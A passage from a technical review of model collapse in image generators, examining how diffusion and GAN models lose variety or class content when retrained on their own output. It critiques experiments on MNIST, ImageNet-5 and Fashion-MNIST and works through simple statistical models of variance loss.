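Pure noise is the extreme case of incompressible data. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image takes one of 256 values at random, storing the image takes all 6,272 bits. But a very short program can generate new images of the same kind. Finzi and colleagues therefore split the shortest description of the data achievable with limited computing into two parts, the length of the model, which they call epiplexity, and the remaining random information. Noise has almost no epiplexity. A loop of models trained on their own output could preserve its variety indefinitely with a simple random-number generator, so data that are hard to compress are not necessarily hard for a model to reproduce.

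A dataset can be compressible by one measure and not by another. Suppose each image is an exact copy of one of ten digit templates, except that a program sets the last bit of each of its 784 pixels at random, a change too small to see. The code length is 3.3 bits for the digit plus 784 for the noise, or about 787 bits, slightly more than the lower estimate for MNIST, even though MNIST's handwriting is far more varied. The intrinsic dimension is also high, because the images around each template vary in 784 directions. But the participation ratio is at most about 9, because the noise contributes almost none of the variance. If an error of one brightness level per pixel is acceptable, each image needs only 3.3 bits.

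Only a small part of a photograph's code length may concern its meaning. A picture of a cat at 128 by 128 pixels might take 127,000 bits, while the caption "a grey cat on a windowsill" takes about 200 even without compression. The caption fits many other photographs, so it can't restore this one, but it works as a lossy code for someone who cares only about the subject. Describing the cat's markings and pose would take more bits than the caption, but probably far fewer than the full image.

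Finzi and colleagues estimated that over 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a much larger set of CIFAR-like images, is random detail, such as exact pixel values. The images had more total information than equal amounts of text or chess games, but less learnable structure than either. Even for MNIST digits, most of the compressed data encodes shades of grey. When Townsend and colleagues used a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels, the compressed size fell from 1.41 to 0.19 bits per pixel, or about 150 bits per digit.

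### How Vats and colleagues use the word

Vats and colleagues call MNIST highly compressible and ImageNet-5 "diversity-demanding". They explain that a few latent dimensions are enough to represent a digit faithfully, whereas photographs need many more. They cite their plots of intrinsic dimension and participation ratio as support. They don't measure code length, so by "compressible" they mean that the data has few dimensions in a neural network's feature space.

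As with FID, the features behind the two sets of plots come from different networks. A classifier keeps features that separate the classes it was trained on, so some of the difference in dimension may come from the networks rather than the images. The plots also pool all classes. This matters for ImageNet-5 because Vats and colleagues built each of its five classes by merging several related ImageNet categories, which adds variety within a class such as "insects".

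Other researchers' pixel-based estimates support the view that digits are more compressible than photographs, although none covers ImageNet-5 itself. They don't show how much of the difference is semantic detail that a model could lose by training on its own output, and how much is unpredictable pixel variation.

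## Digits and animal photographs under repeated generation

The claim that compressibility matters rests on five loops in which Vats and colleagues fed diffusion models their own output, three on MNIST digits and two on ImageNet-5 photographs. On both datasets they tried label-guided retraining and latent feedback, in which a frozen model repeatedly generates images from features of its previous ones. They tried unconditional retraining only on the digits. They added no new real images to any loop after the start.

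### Training and sampling

MNIST consists of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. ImageNet-5 has about 10,000 photographs in each of its five animal classes.

For both datasets, Vats and colleagues used a U-Net, a network that shrinks a noisy image in stages and then enlarges it again while estimating the noise. The design comes from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021). The two networks differed in width, which is measured in channels (the number of feature maps a layer computes side by side), and in how long they trained:

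| | MNIST | ImageNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28, grey | 128 × 128, colour |
| Network width | 64 channels | 128 channels |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Images per step | 256 | 40 |
| Images processed in one training run | 51.2 million | 12 million |
| Network used for scoring | Classifier trained on MNIST | Inception-v3 |
| Label-guided retraining | 100 generations | 10 generations |
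| Unconditional retraining | 100 generations | Not run |
| Latent feedback | 250 iterations | 50 iterations |

The processing totals include repeated passes over the same image. With a training set of 50,000 images, a digit model processes each image about 1,000 times and a photograph model about 240 times.

For each retraining round, Vats and colleagues generated 5,000 images per class. They give the total for the photographs as 50,000, but five classes of 5,000 make 25,000. If 25,000 is right, every photograph model after the first trained on half as many images as the first, and training used each image about 480 times.

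They report one run of each loop, with these outcomes:

| Loop | Spread | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio | Images late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, label-guided | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then rises | Falls | All ten digits, repetitive |
| Digits, unconditional | Falls steadily | Falls, then rises slightly | Falls steadily | Repetitive, some incomplete, no 4s |
| Digits, latent feedback | Rises, then levels off | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off | Fine details eroded |
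| Photographs, label-guided | Falls | Falls | Falls | Hardly any recognisable animals |
| Photographs, latent feedback | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off | Falls quickly, then levels off | Tangled objects with rough signs of their class |

### Digits retrained with labels

In the label-guided loop on MNIST, local drift fell sharply and cumulative drift rose sharply over the first 40 generations. Both then changed more slowly and were flat by about generation 90. Each label still produced its own digit, but the images within a class had come to repeat a few typical forms.

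Spread, intrinsic dimension and participation ratio all fell steeply at first, a pattern Vats and colleagues call coherent contraction. From the middle of the run, intrinsic dimension slowly rose again while the other two stayed level or kept falling, a pattern they call wrinkled contraction.

The later rise in intrinsic dimension could come from the sampler's random variation rather than from a return of variety in handwriting. Once the real differences between 7s have shrunk to the size of that random variation, neighbouring images differ mostly at random, in many directions at once, which can raise the estimate even as the digits become more alike.

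Vats and colleagues also mapped the images with t-SNE, a method that places images with similar features close together on a two-dimensional map. The clusters shrank without mixing, and the researchers credit the class labels with keeping each digit in place. However, according to the caption, they grouped the images by closeness in feature space, not by digit. Ten such groups would look separate even if two digits had begun to blend, so the sample images are better evidence that the digits stayed distinct. The size of a t-SNE cluster is also a poor guide to variety, because the method tends to even out differences in density. The falling spread is a more reliable sign of contraction.

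### Digits retrained without labels

The unconditional loop did not settle within 100 generations. Local drift fell quickly for about 30 generations and then more slowly, with occasional spikes that Vats and colleagues think are probably sudden shifts from one common form to another. Cumulative drift rose in almost a straight line throughout, and spread and participation ratio fell almost as steadily.

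As the digits became more repetitive, more of them were incomplete, with features that placed them on the edges between clusters. The digit 4 disappeared around generation 87 and had not returned by the end of the run.

Ordinary sampling error is very unlikely to explain why the 4s fell from about 10% of the digits to none, since it would typically move a digit's share by only 1.3 percentage points over the whole run. A small bias in the network would be enough to eliminate them. If each new model produced a little over 9% fewer 4s than the one before, their number would fall from 5,000 to less than one after 87 rounds.

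The fixed random seeds are another possible cause. A typical sampling error in one round is about 0.13 percentage points. If reusing the seeds repeated that error in the same direction each round, it would add up to almost 12 points by generation 87. Repeating the run with different seeds would help distinguish these explanations, since a bias in the network should remove the 4s again, while repeated sampling errors might remove a different digit or none.

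The exact generation in which the 4s vanished is also uncertain. This loop had no labels, so Vats and colleagues ran each batch through a digit classifier before measuring it. The classifier might label an incomplete 4 as a 9 or a 1, and its labels also affect the measured spread within each class. After the 4s were gone, the average spread could cover at most nine digits.

Two statements in their paper don't fit this run. They describe the unconditional loop as keeping class identity, which is true of at most nine digits. They also write that it sampled 5,000 images per class, but a model without labels can't draw a set number of each digit. They more likely drew 50,000 images in total, as they state elsewhere. If they had used the classifier to fill a quota of 5,000 for every digit, the 4s could not have disappeared from the training set.

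Comparing this loop with the label-guided one is the cleanest test in the study, because the two share the same dataset, network, training and scoring, and differ mainly in the labels. The loop with labels kept all ten digits and levelled off. Each loop was run only once, though, so it is hard to tell how much the outcome would vary by chance.

### Latent feedback on digits

Vats and colleagues started latent feedback on MNIST from the 10,000 test digits and ran it for 250 iterations. They took the features from one of the later layers of a digit classifier, and the frozen model generated one image from each set of features.

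Every image in this loop has exactly one successor, so the loop consists of 10,000 separate lines of descent, and no form of a digit can spread by being sampled more often than others. Variety falls only when images in different lines become more alike. Each new image can keep some of the slant and stroke width of the last, because the features carry much more information than a label, which only distinguishes ten classes.

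Local drift fell sharply in the first 20 iterations and then stayed at a small constant value, but these small changes slowly added up. Cumulative drift climbed through the first 100 iterations, rose more slowly through the next 100, and levelled off around the 200th.

The spread within classes rose early on, although both counts of dimensions fell. Vats and colleagues call this oblate expansion and compare it to a balloon that flattens and widens when squeezed between two hands. But the spread can rise without the handwriting becoming more varied. Suppose each image keeps the label of the test digit it descends from, and a fifth of the 4s gradually turn into 9s. If the 4s and the 9s each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 3 units apart, the measured spread of the "4" class rises from 1 to about 1.6.

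How well the digits survived is unclear. In their discussion of compressibility, Vats and colleagues write that the digits stayed recognisable for many rounds of latent feedback, and for longer than under retraining. But according to the caption to their sample images, latent feedback gradually loses semantic coherence while both retraining loops keep class identity. The two accounts could partly agree if the digits were still readable after 100 iterations but not after 250. Counting how many images the classifier still assigned to their original digit at each iteration would have settled this.

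The text also describes the graph of this run as showing the first 100 iterations, while the caption gives 200. The horizontal axis shows only the fraction of the run completed, so it is unclear at which iterations the dimension changes.

### Photographs retrained with labels

The photographs deteriorated much sooner. By the fifth generation, nearly all classes had begun to lose their meaning, so Vats and colleagues ended the run after ten generations. Spread, intrinsic dimension and participation ratio fell steeply throughout. Local and cumulative drift changed sharply in the first few generations and hardly at all in the last three.

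The paper describes the final images both as simple textures or blobs of colour and as nearly random noise with only faint silhouettes of objects. These descriptions conflict on compressibility, since simple textures and blobs compress much better than noise. The falling dimensions don't show which description is right, because Inception-v3 may give very similar features to all images of noise.

The photographs did not end up as a single template per class, however. Five single templates could give a participation ratio of at most 4, whereas the marks on the graph of this ratio run from 30 to 75. On the graph of spread, the marks run from 11.2 to 13.6, so spread can't have fallen by much more than a quarter, even though the animals had almost disappeared. For the digits, they run from 0.2 to 1.0, which leaves room for a much larger proportional change. The two scales come from different networks,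 so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the sample images, in which the digits lost much of their variety but stayed recognizable, while the photographs still differed from one another after their subjects had become unrecognizable.

Vats and colleagues interpret the flat drift curves as a sign that the loop had reached its stationary distribution. Three generations are limited evidence for this, especially as the other measures were still falling. For their CycleGAN and audio loops, Vats and colleagues decided that they could not estimate drift reliably because the output had moved too far from anything the scoring networks were trained on. The same objection applies to photographs that no longer show animals. If Inception-v3 extracts similar features from successive generations of meaningless images, drift will look small however much the pixels change.

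### Latent feedback on photographs

Vats and colleagues ran the latent-feedback loop on ImageNet-5 using a single model trained on 50,000 photographs and features from Inception-v3. They started the loop from 10,000 photographs, 2,000 from each class. Over 50 iterations, the images kept rough signs of their class, but the objects in them became tangled. Both drift curves changed quickly in the first few iterations and then flattened.

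Spread and intrinsic dimension rose early while the participation ratio fell sharply. Images within a class grew further apart, and close neighbours differed in more ways, but fewer directions accounted for most of the variance across the whole set. Vats and colleagues call this "wrinkled expansion".

These results need some caution because the same network, Inception-v3, both guides the loop and measures its output. Detail that the network ignores could disappear without affecting the next image or the measurements. The starting photographs were probably also easier for the model than the starting digits, which came from a separate test set. ImageNet-5 contains only about 50,000 images and the model trained on 50,000, so it must already have seen most or all of the starting photographs.

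The two photograph loops are useful to compare because they share a dataset, a network design and a training recipe. Retraining destroyed most class content within five generations, but latent feedback left rough signs of it after 50. The model in the latent feedback loop is frozen, so it can't forget what it learned from real photographs, and it receives a detailed description of each image instead of one of five labels.

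### Differences between the two datasets

Vats and colleagues write that the photographs lost their content quickly "despite identical sampling budgets and optimization settings", but their methods section gives different numbers of training steps and images per step for the two datasets. The sampling budgets also differ if each photograph model produced only 25,000 images. The loops did share the general network design, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters) and the 1,000 denoising steps.

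Resolution and colour could matter even if the subjects were equally simple. The network has to keep far more parts of the image consistent in a large photograph than in a digit, including parts that are far apart. For example, a wading bird's legs have to meet its body, and small mistakes in each round could gradually break such connections.

The labels also differ in breadth. "Seven" describes a fairly narrow set of shapes, whereas "insect" covers several merged ImageNet categories. A photograph model therefore has to learn more variety for each label, and the label helps it less in restoring what its training images have lost.

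Guidance, the most important setting in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, may also have affected the results, but the description of the label-guided runs doesn't give its strength. Even if the digit and photograph runs used the same strength, the comparison might not be fair, because the best value can differ between datasets.

The scoring also differs. Vats and colleagues used a separate network for each dataset, and for the photographs they computed FID from the classification layer of Inception-v3 but the other measures from the layer before it. The drift and dimension curves for the photographs therefore describe different sets of features. A drift curve could flatten while a dimension curve kept falling because the classification layer discards information that the earlier layer retains.

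The graphs also show every run at the same width, so ten generations of photographs take up as much space as 100 generations of digits. Two curves that look equally steep can therefore differ tenfold in speed. The label-guided digits took about 90 generations to level off, and the photographs took about seven.

### The first photograph model

The photograph loop may also have started from a weaker model. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their 256-channel model for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels for 4.36 million steps of 256 images each. It processed about 1.1 billion images, 93 times as many as in one training run on ImageNet-5. A network with half as many channels also has about a quarter as many parameters, if the rest of the layout is the same.

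Dhariwal and Nichol's model had a harder task because the full ImageNet collection has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, so the raw totals exaggerate the difference. Their model was trained on each photograph about 870 times, compared with 240 times for the first ImageNet-5 model. The digit models had a much simpler task but were trained on each image about as often as Dhariwal and Nichol's model.

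A weak training recipe does damage in every round. If each model passes on 80% of the class content in its training images, 33% remains after five rounds. If each passed on 99%, the content would take about 110 rounds to fall that far. A moderate difference in model quality could therefore make a very large difference in how many rounds the loops last.

Theory supports the idea that these errors build up. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied loops that receive some fresh real data in every round. They found that when the errors are small, the distance from the real data behaves like a sum of each round's errors, with older errors counting for less. With 10% fresh data, an error made ten rounds ago counts for 12% of its original size. This discount comes from the fresh data, which the loops on digits and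 photographs did not have.

Khelifa and colleagues also expect the smallest achievable error to depend on the intrinsic dimension of the data. For the same number of training images, photographs would then be harder to learn than digits in every round. The first model's weakness could therefore come partly from the photographs' intrinsic dimension and partly from a training budget that was too small for them. Since the two datasets differ in both respects, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

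The latent-feedback loop is some evidence that the photograph models were not very poor to begin with, because a model with the same design and training produced images with recognisable signs of their class for 50 iterations. But that model received detailed features of a real photograph in its first round. Generating a convincing insect from the label alone is harder, so a model could do badly at it despite doing well with those features. Comparing the label-guided model's first samples with real photographs, using precision and recall, would show how much realism and variety were missing before the loop began.

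Digits can also deteriorate quickly under a different training regime. Cai and colleagues ran purely synthetic loops on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. For each dataset, they trained a model on all the real images, then fine-tuned it for five rounds, each with three passes over 1,000 generated images. Performance worsened on both datasets over the five rounds. Each round processed only 3,000 images, compared with 51.2 million for the digit models of Vats and colleagues, and started from the previous model instead of from scratch.

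## Classes that survive while their variety disappears

Counting the images in each class is an easy check on a training loop, and it can reveal a large loss, such as the disappearance of the digit 4 from the unconditional digit loop. But the count is the same whether the images in a class are varied, identical or barely recognisable.

To examine the images within a class, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the class's region from its core. The region contains every image that a classifier assigns to the class, and the core contains only the most characteristic ones. As in the earlier example of two groups, noise can push stray images from a common class into the region of a rare class while scattering the images in the rare class's core.

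### Bags among T-shirts

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing and accessories. They used T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one, and trained the models without labels. Each model learned from only 128 images. The first model's images were all real. In each of the six later rounds, a fixed number were newly sampled from the real data and the previous model generated the rest. In the main comparison, bags made up 20% of the real data, and each of these rounds used 72 real images and 56 synthetic ones.

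The generator combined a variational autoencoder, which reduced each image to a code of eight numbers, with a flow-matching model, which learned to produce new codes. Like a diffusion model, a flow-matching model turns random noise into data in small steps. A separate classifier, which stayed fixed throughout, determined which images counted as bags. An image belonged to the core if its bag score from the classifier was at least the median score of correctly classified real bags. About half of the real bags met this standard, and they made up 9.95% of all real images.

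In part of the study, the researchers also added noise to the synthetic images before training on them. They shifted each image's code by a random amount with a standard deviation 0.75 times that of the model's codes, then decoded the result into a new image. They measured each model's output without this noise.

After six rounds with added noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57.4% of its level in the real data. Someone monitoring only the proportion of bags would have missed this drop. In the same loop without the noise, the share of typical bags was 81.9% of its level in the real data.

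To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues tracked how the noise moved the 56 synthetic images into and out of each set. Averaged over the rounds, the noise raised the share of apparent bags from 21.8% to 24.0% and lowered the share of typical bags from 6.5% to 2.8%. Between 67% and 76% of the typical bags left the core in each round. The bags that left made up about 4.6% of the synthetic images, while only about 0.9% entered.

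A rare class gains from such exchanges because more images lie outside it than inside. If the noise gives every image the same probability ℓ of crossing the border, in either direction, a region with share q ends up with

q + ℓ(1 − 2q).

With q = 20% and ℓ = 4%, the share rises to 22.4%. The core loses images because it surrounds a peak in the distribution. Images are packed more densely inside the core than just outside it, so random movement carries more of them out than in.

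The real images limited the loss of typical bags. In each round, the 72 real images contained about 7.2 typical bags on average and the 56 noisy ones about 1.6, so typical bags made up 6.8% of the training set, or 69% of their share of the real data. The final models produced an even smaller share, so they must have lost some typical bags beyond those already missing from their training data.

### Losses with and without added noise

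The inflow and outflow figures and the fall to 57% depend on the added noise, but the core can also empty without it. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if typical bags ended below half of their real share, and they ran each setting many times:

| Noise added | Real images per round, out of 128 | Runs | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 192 | 42% |
| No | 72 | 576 | 9% |
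| Yes | 72 | 192 | 35% |
| Yes | 112 | 576 | 8% |

With 72 real images per round, the noise raised the failure rate from 9% to 35%. But with eight real images, 42% of runs failed without noise. In another set of noise-free runs, bags made up between 1.25% and 12.5% of the real data, and the failure rate exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings.

Chance explains part of these failures. When bags make up 20% of the data, 128 images contain only about 13 typical bags, and fewer when bags are rarer. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often runs would fail if each model reproduced the proportions in its training set. For the noise-free runs, the calculated failure rates were 22% with eight real images and 4% with 72, about half the actual rates or less. The generators must therefore have introduced further random variation or systematic losses. The fall to 81.9% without noise suggests systematic losses,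 because random variation alone would leave the average share unchanged.

Each model in these experiments was trained on only 128 images, compared with 50,000 in the digit loops of Vats and colleagues, and the tests with added noise used only one pair of clothing classes at one level of rarity. Larger training sets would make chance failures less common, but the noise would still push typical bags out of the core because that effect does not depend on the sample size.

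### When typical examples vanish and when they take over

The core of a distribution can shrink in a training loop, contrary to the simple picture in which the loop converges on typical templates. Both outcomes are possible because sharpened sampling pulls samples towards the peaks of the distribution, while added noise scatters them.

A single feature shows how the two combine. Suppose its variance within a class is 1 in the real data, and the loop receives no real data after the start. If sharpening divides the variance by 1.1 in each round and noise then adds s², the variance v follows

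vₙ₊₁ = vₙ/1.1 + s²,

and settles at 11 × s². Let the core be the middle half of the real class. With weak noise (s² = 0.01), the variance settles at 0.11 and the core ends up with 96% of the samples, so the class has contracted to a template. With stronger noise (s² = 0.2), the variance settles at 2.2 and the core keeps only 35%. The two effects cancel when s² is about 0.09.

In the bag experiment, the noise had 0.56 times the variance of the model's codes, far above that break-even point. The models also had no labels to steer their output back towards bags. With strong guidance and little noise, the opposite would probably happen, and typical bags would replace the unusual ones.

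"Typical" has two meanings here. A template is a common form of a class, whereas the core of the bag class consists of images that the classifier can easily tell from T-shirts. If a loop turned every bag into a copy of one unmistakable bag, the core would hold about twice its share in the real data even though the bags had lost all variety, so a full core does not prove diversity. An emptying core can mean that the bags are becoming harder to recognise, which is closer to what happened to the animal photographs than to what happened to the digits.

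Stray points from a common cluster can also fill a rare cluster's core. Zhang and colleagues ran similar loops on points in a plane, grouped into a common cluster and a rare one, with 40 real points out of 128 in each round. With strong noise and a small diffusion model, the rare cluster's core failed in 26% of runs when the cluster made up 5% of the real data, but in only 2.5% when it made up 0.6%. The noise probably scattered enough points from the common cluster into the core to keep its share above the threshold, which is very low for so rare a cluster, so the rarer cluster is unlikely to have actually survived better.

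The sampler also affected what ended up in the rare region. With the same noise and a rare cluster of 5%, outliers made up 14% of the points in that region by the sixth round when the diffusion model used its usual random sampler. They made up 47% with the standard version of DDIM, a sampler that adds no randomness while it removes noise.

### Artefacts on faces and vanishing variety in digits

Alemohammad and colleagues had already found that how samples are drawn affects whether quality or diversity suffers more. Their 2024 paper includes full-replacement loops on faces and digits, in which they measured quality by precision and diversity by recall.

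Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on faces without labels. The first model learned from 70,000 photographs in the FFHQ collection, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and each later model learned from 70,000 images made by the one before. A faint cross-hatched pattern appeared on the generated faces and grew stronger with each generation. The researchers suggest that the network's design may cause this pattern. Precision and recall both fell over five generations, even though the images still showed faces.

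They then repeated the loop with truncation, a setting that pulls a generator's random inputs towards their average. This usually makes the images cleaner but less varied. With truncation at 0.7, where 1 means none, precision rose but recall fell faster than before. By the fifth generation, the faces were visibly more alike.

In an experiment on MNIST, diffusion models with class labels trained on 60,000 digits per generation. Without guidance, the ten classes drifted away from the real digits and eventually merged into one cluster, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With slight guidance, equivalent to a scale of 1.25 where 1 means none, the digits stayed realistic, but each class contracted around a single drawing and recall fell to zero.

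Counting images by the label used to generate them would have revealed neither failure. The unguided digits became unrecognisable even though they were generated with labels, whereas the label-guided digits of Vats and colleagues were still readable after 100 generations. The training recipe or the sampling settings must therefore make a large difference.

The two digit loops began with the same data and differed only in guidance, yet one lost its semantic detail and the other kept that detail but lost its variety. The compressibility of the original digits therefore cannot explain the difference, though it could still affect how quickly each kind of loss occurs.

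Alemohammad and colleagues chose recall partly because overall variance was a poor guide to lost groups. They simulated a loop on points in 25 clusters for 2,000 generations and watched the clusters disappear. Overall variance did not decline as smoothly as recall. The average variance within a cluster also tracked the loss well, but calculating it requires knowing where the clusters are, which is impractical for photographs.

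### Variety within classes of photographs

A balanced set of classes can cover little of the real data even without repeated training. *GenSyn10* (2026) is a synthetic counterpart to CIFAR-10, made with three text-to-image models and 1,000 prompts for each of the ten classes. Its recall is 0.263, so the generated images cover about a quarter of the real photographs. Part of the gap may be due to style, since the images come from general-purpose generators.

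When models are trained repeatedly on their own output, selecting which samples to keep can reduce coverage further. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, tested several ways of choosing synthetic images. Their first CIFAR-10 model trained on all 50,000 real training images. In each later round, the current model generated 200,000 candidates, a selection rule added 50,000 of them to a growing pool, and the next model trained on 50,000 images drawn from that pool. The real images were not in the pool and served only as a reference for selection.

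After ten rounds, recall was 0.48 with random selection and 0.35 with selection of the images closest to the centre of the reference features. Choosing central images did not improve fidelity either, as precision was 0.50, compared with 0.53 for random selection. The lower recall fits the idea that favouring typical examples reduces variety, but the same rule gave higher recall than random selection on two other datasets. Recall was 0.58 compared with 0.53 on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes, and 0.46 compared with 0.28 on the CelebA faces. Choosing central images may also have removed bad samples whose effects would otherwise have built up.

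The setting was also unusual, because Qiao and colleagues divided the real images unevenly among ten holders to imitate hospitals or banks that can't share data. This skewed the reference for selection. Recall over the whole of CIFAR-10 also can't show how much of the loss of variety occurred within classes and how much came from a change in the balance between them.

In some loops, class counts do reveal the loss of diversity. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a CIFAR-10 diffusion model generated 20,000 images per round, and a simulated preference rule selected 10,000 of them for the next round of fine-tuning. The rule was based on a classifier's probabilities for the ten classes, so it could favour one class over another. When no real data was added, the output concentrated on a single class. The images also grew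 blurry and lost fine detail, which a class count would not have detected.

### Variety within a prompt

For a text-to-image model, a caption plays much the same role as a class label. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for ten generations on images it had made. They used the same 1,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, in every generation, so no subject could drop out of the captions.

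Hu and colleagues measured variety with CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared feature space. The variance of the image features fell four times as fast as it did when they fine-tuned the model on the real photographs. Yet the images matched their captions better with each generation, also as measured by CLIP. They link the two trends because objects and fine details that the captions did not mention disappeared, especially from the backgrounds, which left less in each picture to distract from the caption.

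An automatic check of the subject would record this loss of variety as an improvement. However, the variance covers images for all captions together, so it doesn't show how much two images made from the same caption still differed.

Hu and colleagues also generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations from gender-neutral prompts and used a classifier to label the gender of the person in each. After ten generations, the share of women had generally risen, even in occupations where the first model already showed mostly women, although the captions used for fine-tuning contained no information about gender. Colours had also become more saturated, and the researchers suspected a connection. When they reduced the saturation of the synthetic images after every round, the gender balance moved back towards that of the first model for most occupations.

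In other experiments with Stable Diffusion, retraining damaged both fidelity and variety. Vats and colleagues report that when Bohacek and Farid retrained version 2.1 on its own images of faces, the faces became severely distorted and very similar after five rounds. This happened even when only 3% of the images used for retraining were synthetic.

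## Does compressible data speed up the loss?

Alemohammad and colleagues' two digit loops started from the same data and failed in opposite ways, so compressibility alone can't determine what a loop loses. It might still determine how soon. Vats and colleagues write that compressibility "primarily governs the timeline and the failure mode". They infer this from the contrast between digits and photographs, without working out a mechanism. An argument for it could run as follows:

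1. Compressible data has few ways to vary.
2. A model learns the shared pattern easily and treats departures from it as rare.
3. Each round of sampling and retraining drops some departures.
4. The samples therefore soon become templates.

### From few ways to vary to templates

Pope and colleagues estimate that digits vary in fewer independent directions than photographs, roughly 10 compared with 35. But data can be compressible for different reasons, and two almost equally compressible datasets can lose diversity at very different rates. Suppose the 7s in one dataset come in four equally common forms, so recording the form of each drawing takes 2 bits. In another dataset, 86% of the 7s have the same form and 1,000 equally rare forms share the other 14%, which takes an average of 1.98 bits. If a training loop draws 5,000 samples per round, chance typically moves the share of each common form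 in the first dataset by about 6 percentage points in 100 rounds. In the second dataset, it eliminates about 89% of the rare forms within ten rounds.

Sharpened sampling widens the gap. If each round raises the probabilities to the power 1.1, the four equal forms stay equal apart from chance differences, which later rounds amplify. The combined share of the rare forms falls from 14% to 6% after one round and 2.5% after two. The speed of the loss depends on how much of the variety lies in rare forms, and neither the number of bits nor the number of dimensions measures that.

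A model can also learn an easy pattern without neglecting departures from it. If it has fitted the 7s accurately, it draws barred 7s as often as they occur in the data, and simple data should make such accuracy easier to achieve. However, Shi and colleagues found that diffusion models copied more when their training set had low entropy. Models trained on simple data might therefore start closer to copying, if that data has low entropy to begin with. But this finding comes from loops on CIFAR-10 photographs and faces. The entropy estimate also depends on the number of dimensions and the scale of the distances, so values for grey digits and colour photographs aren't directly comparable.

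There is better support for the step in which each round drops some departures. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied a loop in which each model exactly reproduces the word frequencies of its training sample. A word that occurs λ times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). The time it takes to forget a word is therefore roughly proportional to its original count. For words that make up a small part of a large dataset, their recursion gives these chances of loss:

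| Occurrences in the original data | Lost within 10 rounds | Lost within 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 14% |

How soon the word is lost here depends only on its own count, however compressible the rest of the data is. Compressible data would lose its departures from the pattern sooner only if each departure were rarer.

Khelifa and colleagues also argue that how long errors persist doesn't depend on data complexity. They compared a training loop on a simple mixture of bell curves with one on Fashion-MNIST, whose images have 78 times as many dimensions, and found matching patterns of persistence. But they calculated each error's contribution by multiplying its measured size by a discount that depends only on the share of fresh data and the error's age, so the formula accounts for much of the match. Errors could also be larger for complex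 data even if they fade at the same rate.

The argument's last step is that samples *soon* become templates. Chance alone is too slow to cause this, since it takes thousands of rounds to make common forms alike. Sharpening is fast enough, but it divides the variance of a bell curve by the same factor in every direction, whether there are ten dimensions or 100. The argument still needs evidence that networks or samplers sharpen compressible data more strongly than other data, and the training loops on digits and photographs don't isolate such an effect.

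### Refitting a bell curve in many dimensions

A simple calculation gives the opposite ranking, with complex data losing variety sooner. A program draws samples from a d-dimensional bell curve, computes their covariance matrix, and uses a bell curve with that covariance for the next round. Let ν be the degrees of freedom, which here is the number of samples minus one because the program also estimates the mean. The determinant of the covariance matrix, det Σ, is the product of the variances along its principal directions, so its logarithm measures how much space the data takes up.

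Each round multiplies the determinant by d independent random factors. The ith factor is the sum of ν − i + 1 squared draws from a standard bell curve, divided by ν. On average, its logarithm is about −i/ν. Of this, (i − 1)/ν comes from the sum having fewer than ν terms. The remaining 1/ν arises because the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity is, on average, lower than the logarithm of its average. Adding up the d factors gives

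expected change in ln(det Σ) ≈ −d(d + 1)/(2ν),

or about −(d + 1)/(2ν) per direction. The number d(d + 1)/2 is how many separate variances and covariances the program has to estimate. A more complex dataset therefore loses space faster because the same sample has to determine more quantities.

The table shows results for ν = 1,000 when every direction starts with equal variance. "Typical variance" is the geometric mean of the variances across directions.

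| Dimensions | Quantities to estimate | Rounds until the typical variance halves | Participation ratio after 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 693 | 1 |
| 10 | 55 | 126 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 13 | 43 |

At equal sample size, simpler data lasts longer in this model. The 100-dimensional data would need about nine times as many samples to last as long as the 10-dimensional data.

The average variance over all directions stays the same in expectation, because the program divides by ν, but a few directions gain variance while most lose it. Chance alone can therefore make data contract towards a few directions, which is the pattern Vats and colleagues observed in their image loops. The contraction is faster when the data start with more directions.

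But chance would reduce diversity far too slowly to explain their results. Suppose each class has 5,000 images and we use the intrinsic dimension for d. At 43 dimensions, the top of the range that Pope and colleagues found for ImageNet, the typical variance would fall by about 2% in five rounds, but the photographs had lost most of their content by then. At 13 dimensions, the top of the range for MNIST, it would fall by 13% in 100 rounds. These figures are rough, since images lie near a curved surface and don't form a single bell curve.

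The dimension effect also depends on the program estimating every correlation from its samples. If the directions' independence were built into the program and it estimated only their variances, the typical variance would halve in about 693 rounds for any number of dimensions. An image network is probably between these two cases, because it is designed to treat nearby pixels as related.

The calculation also leaves out sharpening, copying and the network's own bias. Shi and colleagues point out that variance usually becomes negligible only after an extremely large number of rounds, whereas the quality and diversity of generated images deteriorate quickly. A single bell curve has no templates either. Suresh and colleagues analysed two equal bell curves in one dimension and found that they narrow at a similar rate to one, so a second template need not change how fast variance is lost.

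Finally, the calculation assumes that each round's data fully replaces the earlier data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* analyzes a program that instead keeps all earlier data and refits the bell curve to the whole pool. It proves that with 1,000 original examples, the expected variance never falls by more than 0.2% in any direction, however many dimensions or rounds there are, even if every later example is synthetic.

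### Three meanings of "faster"

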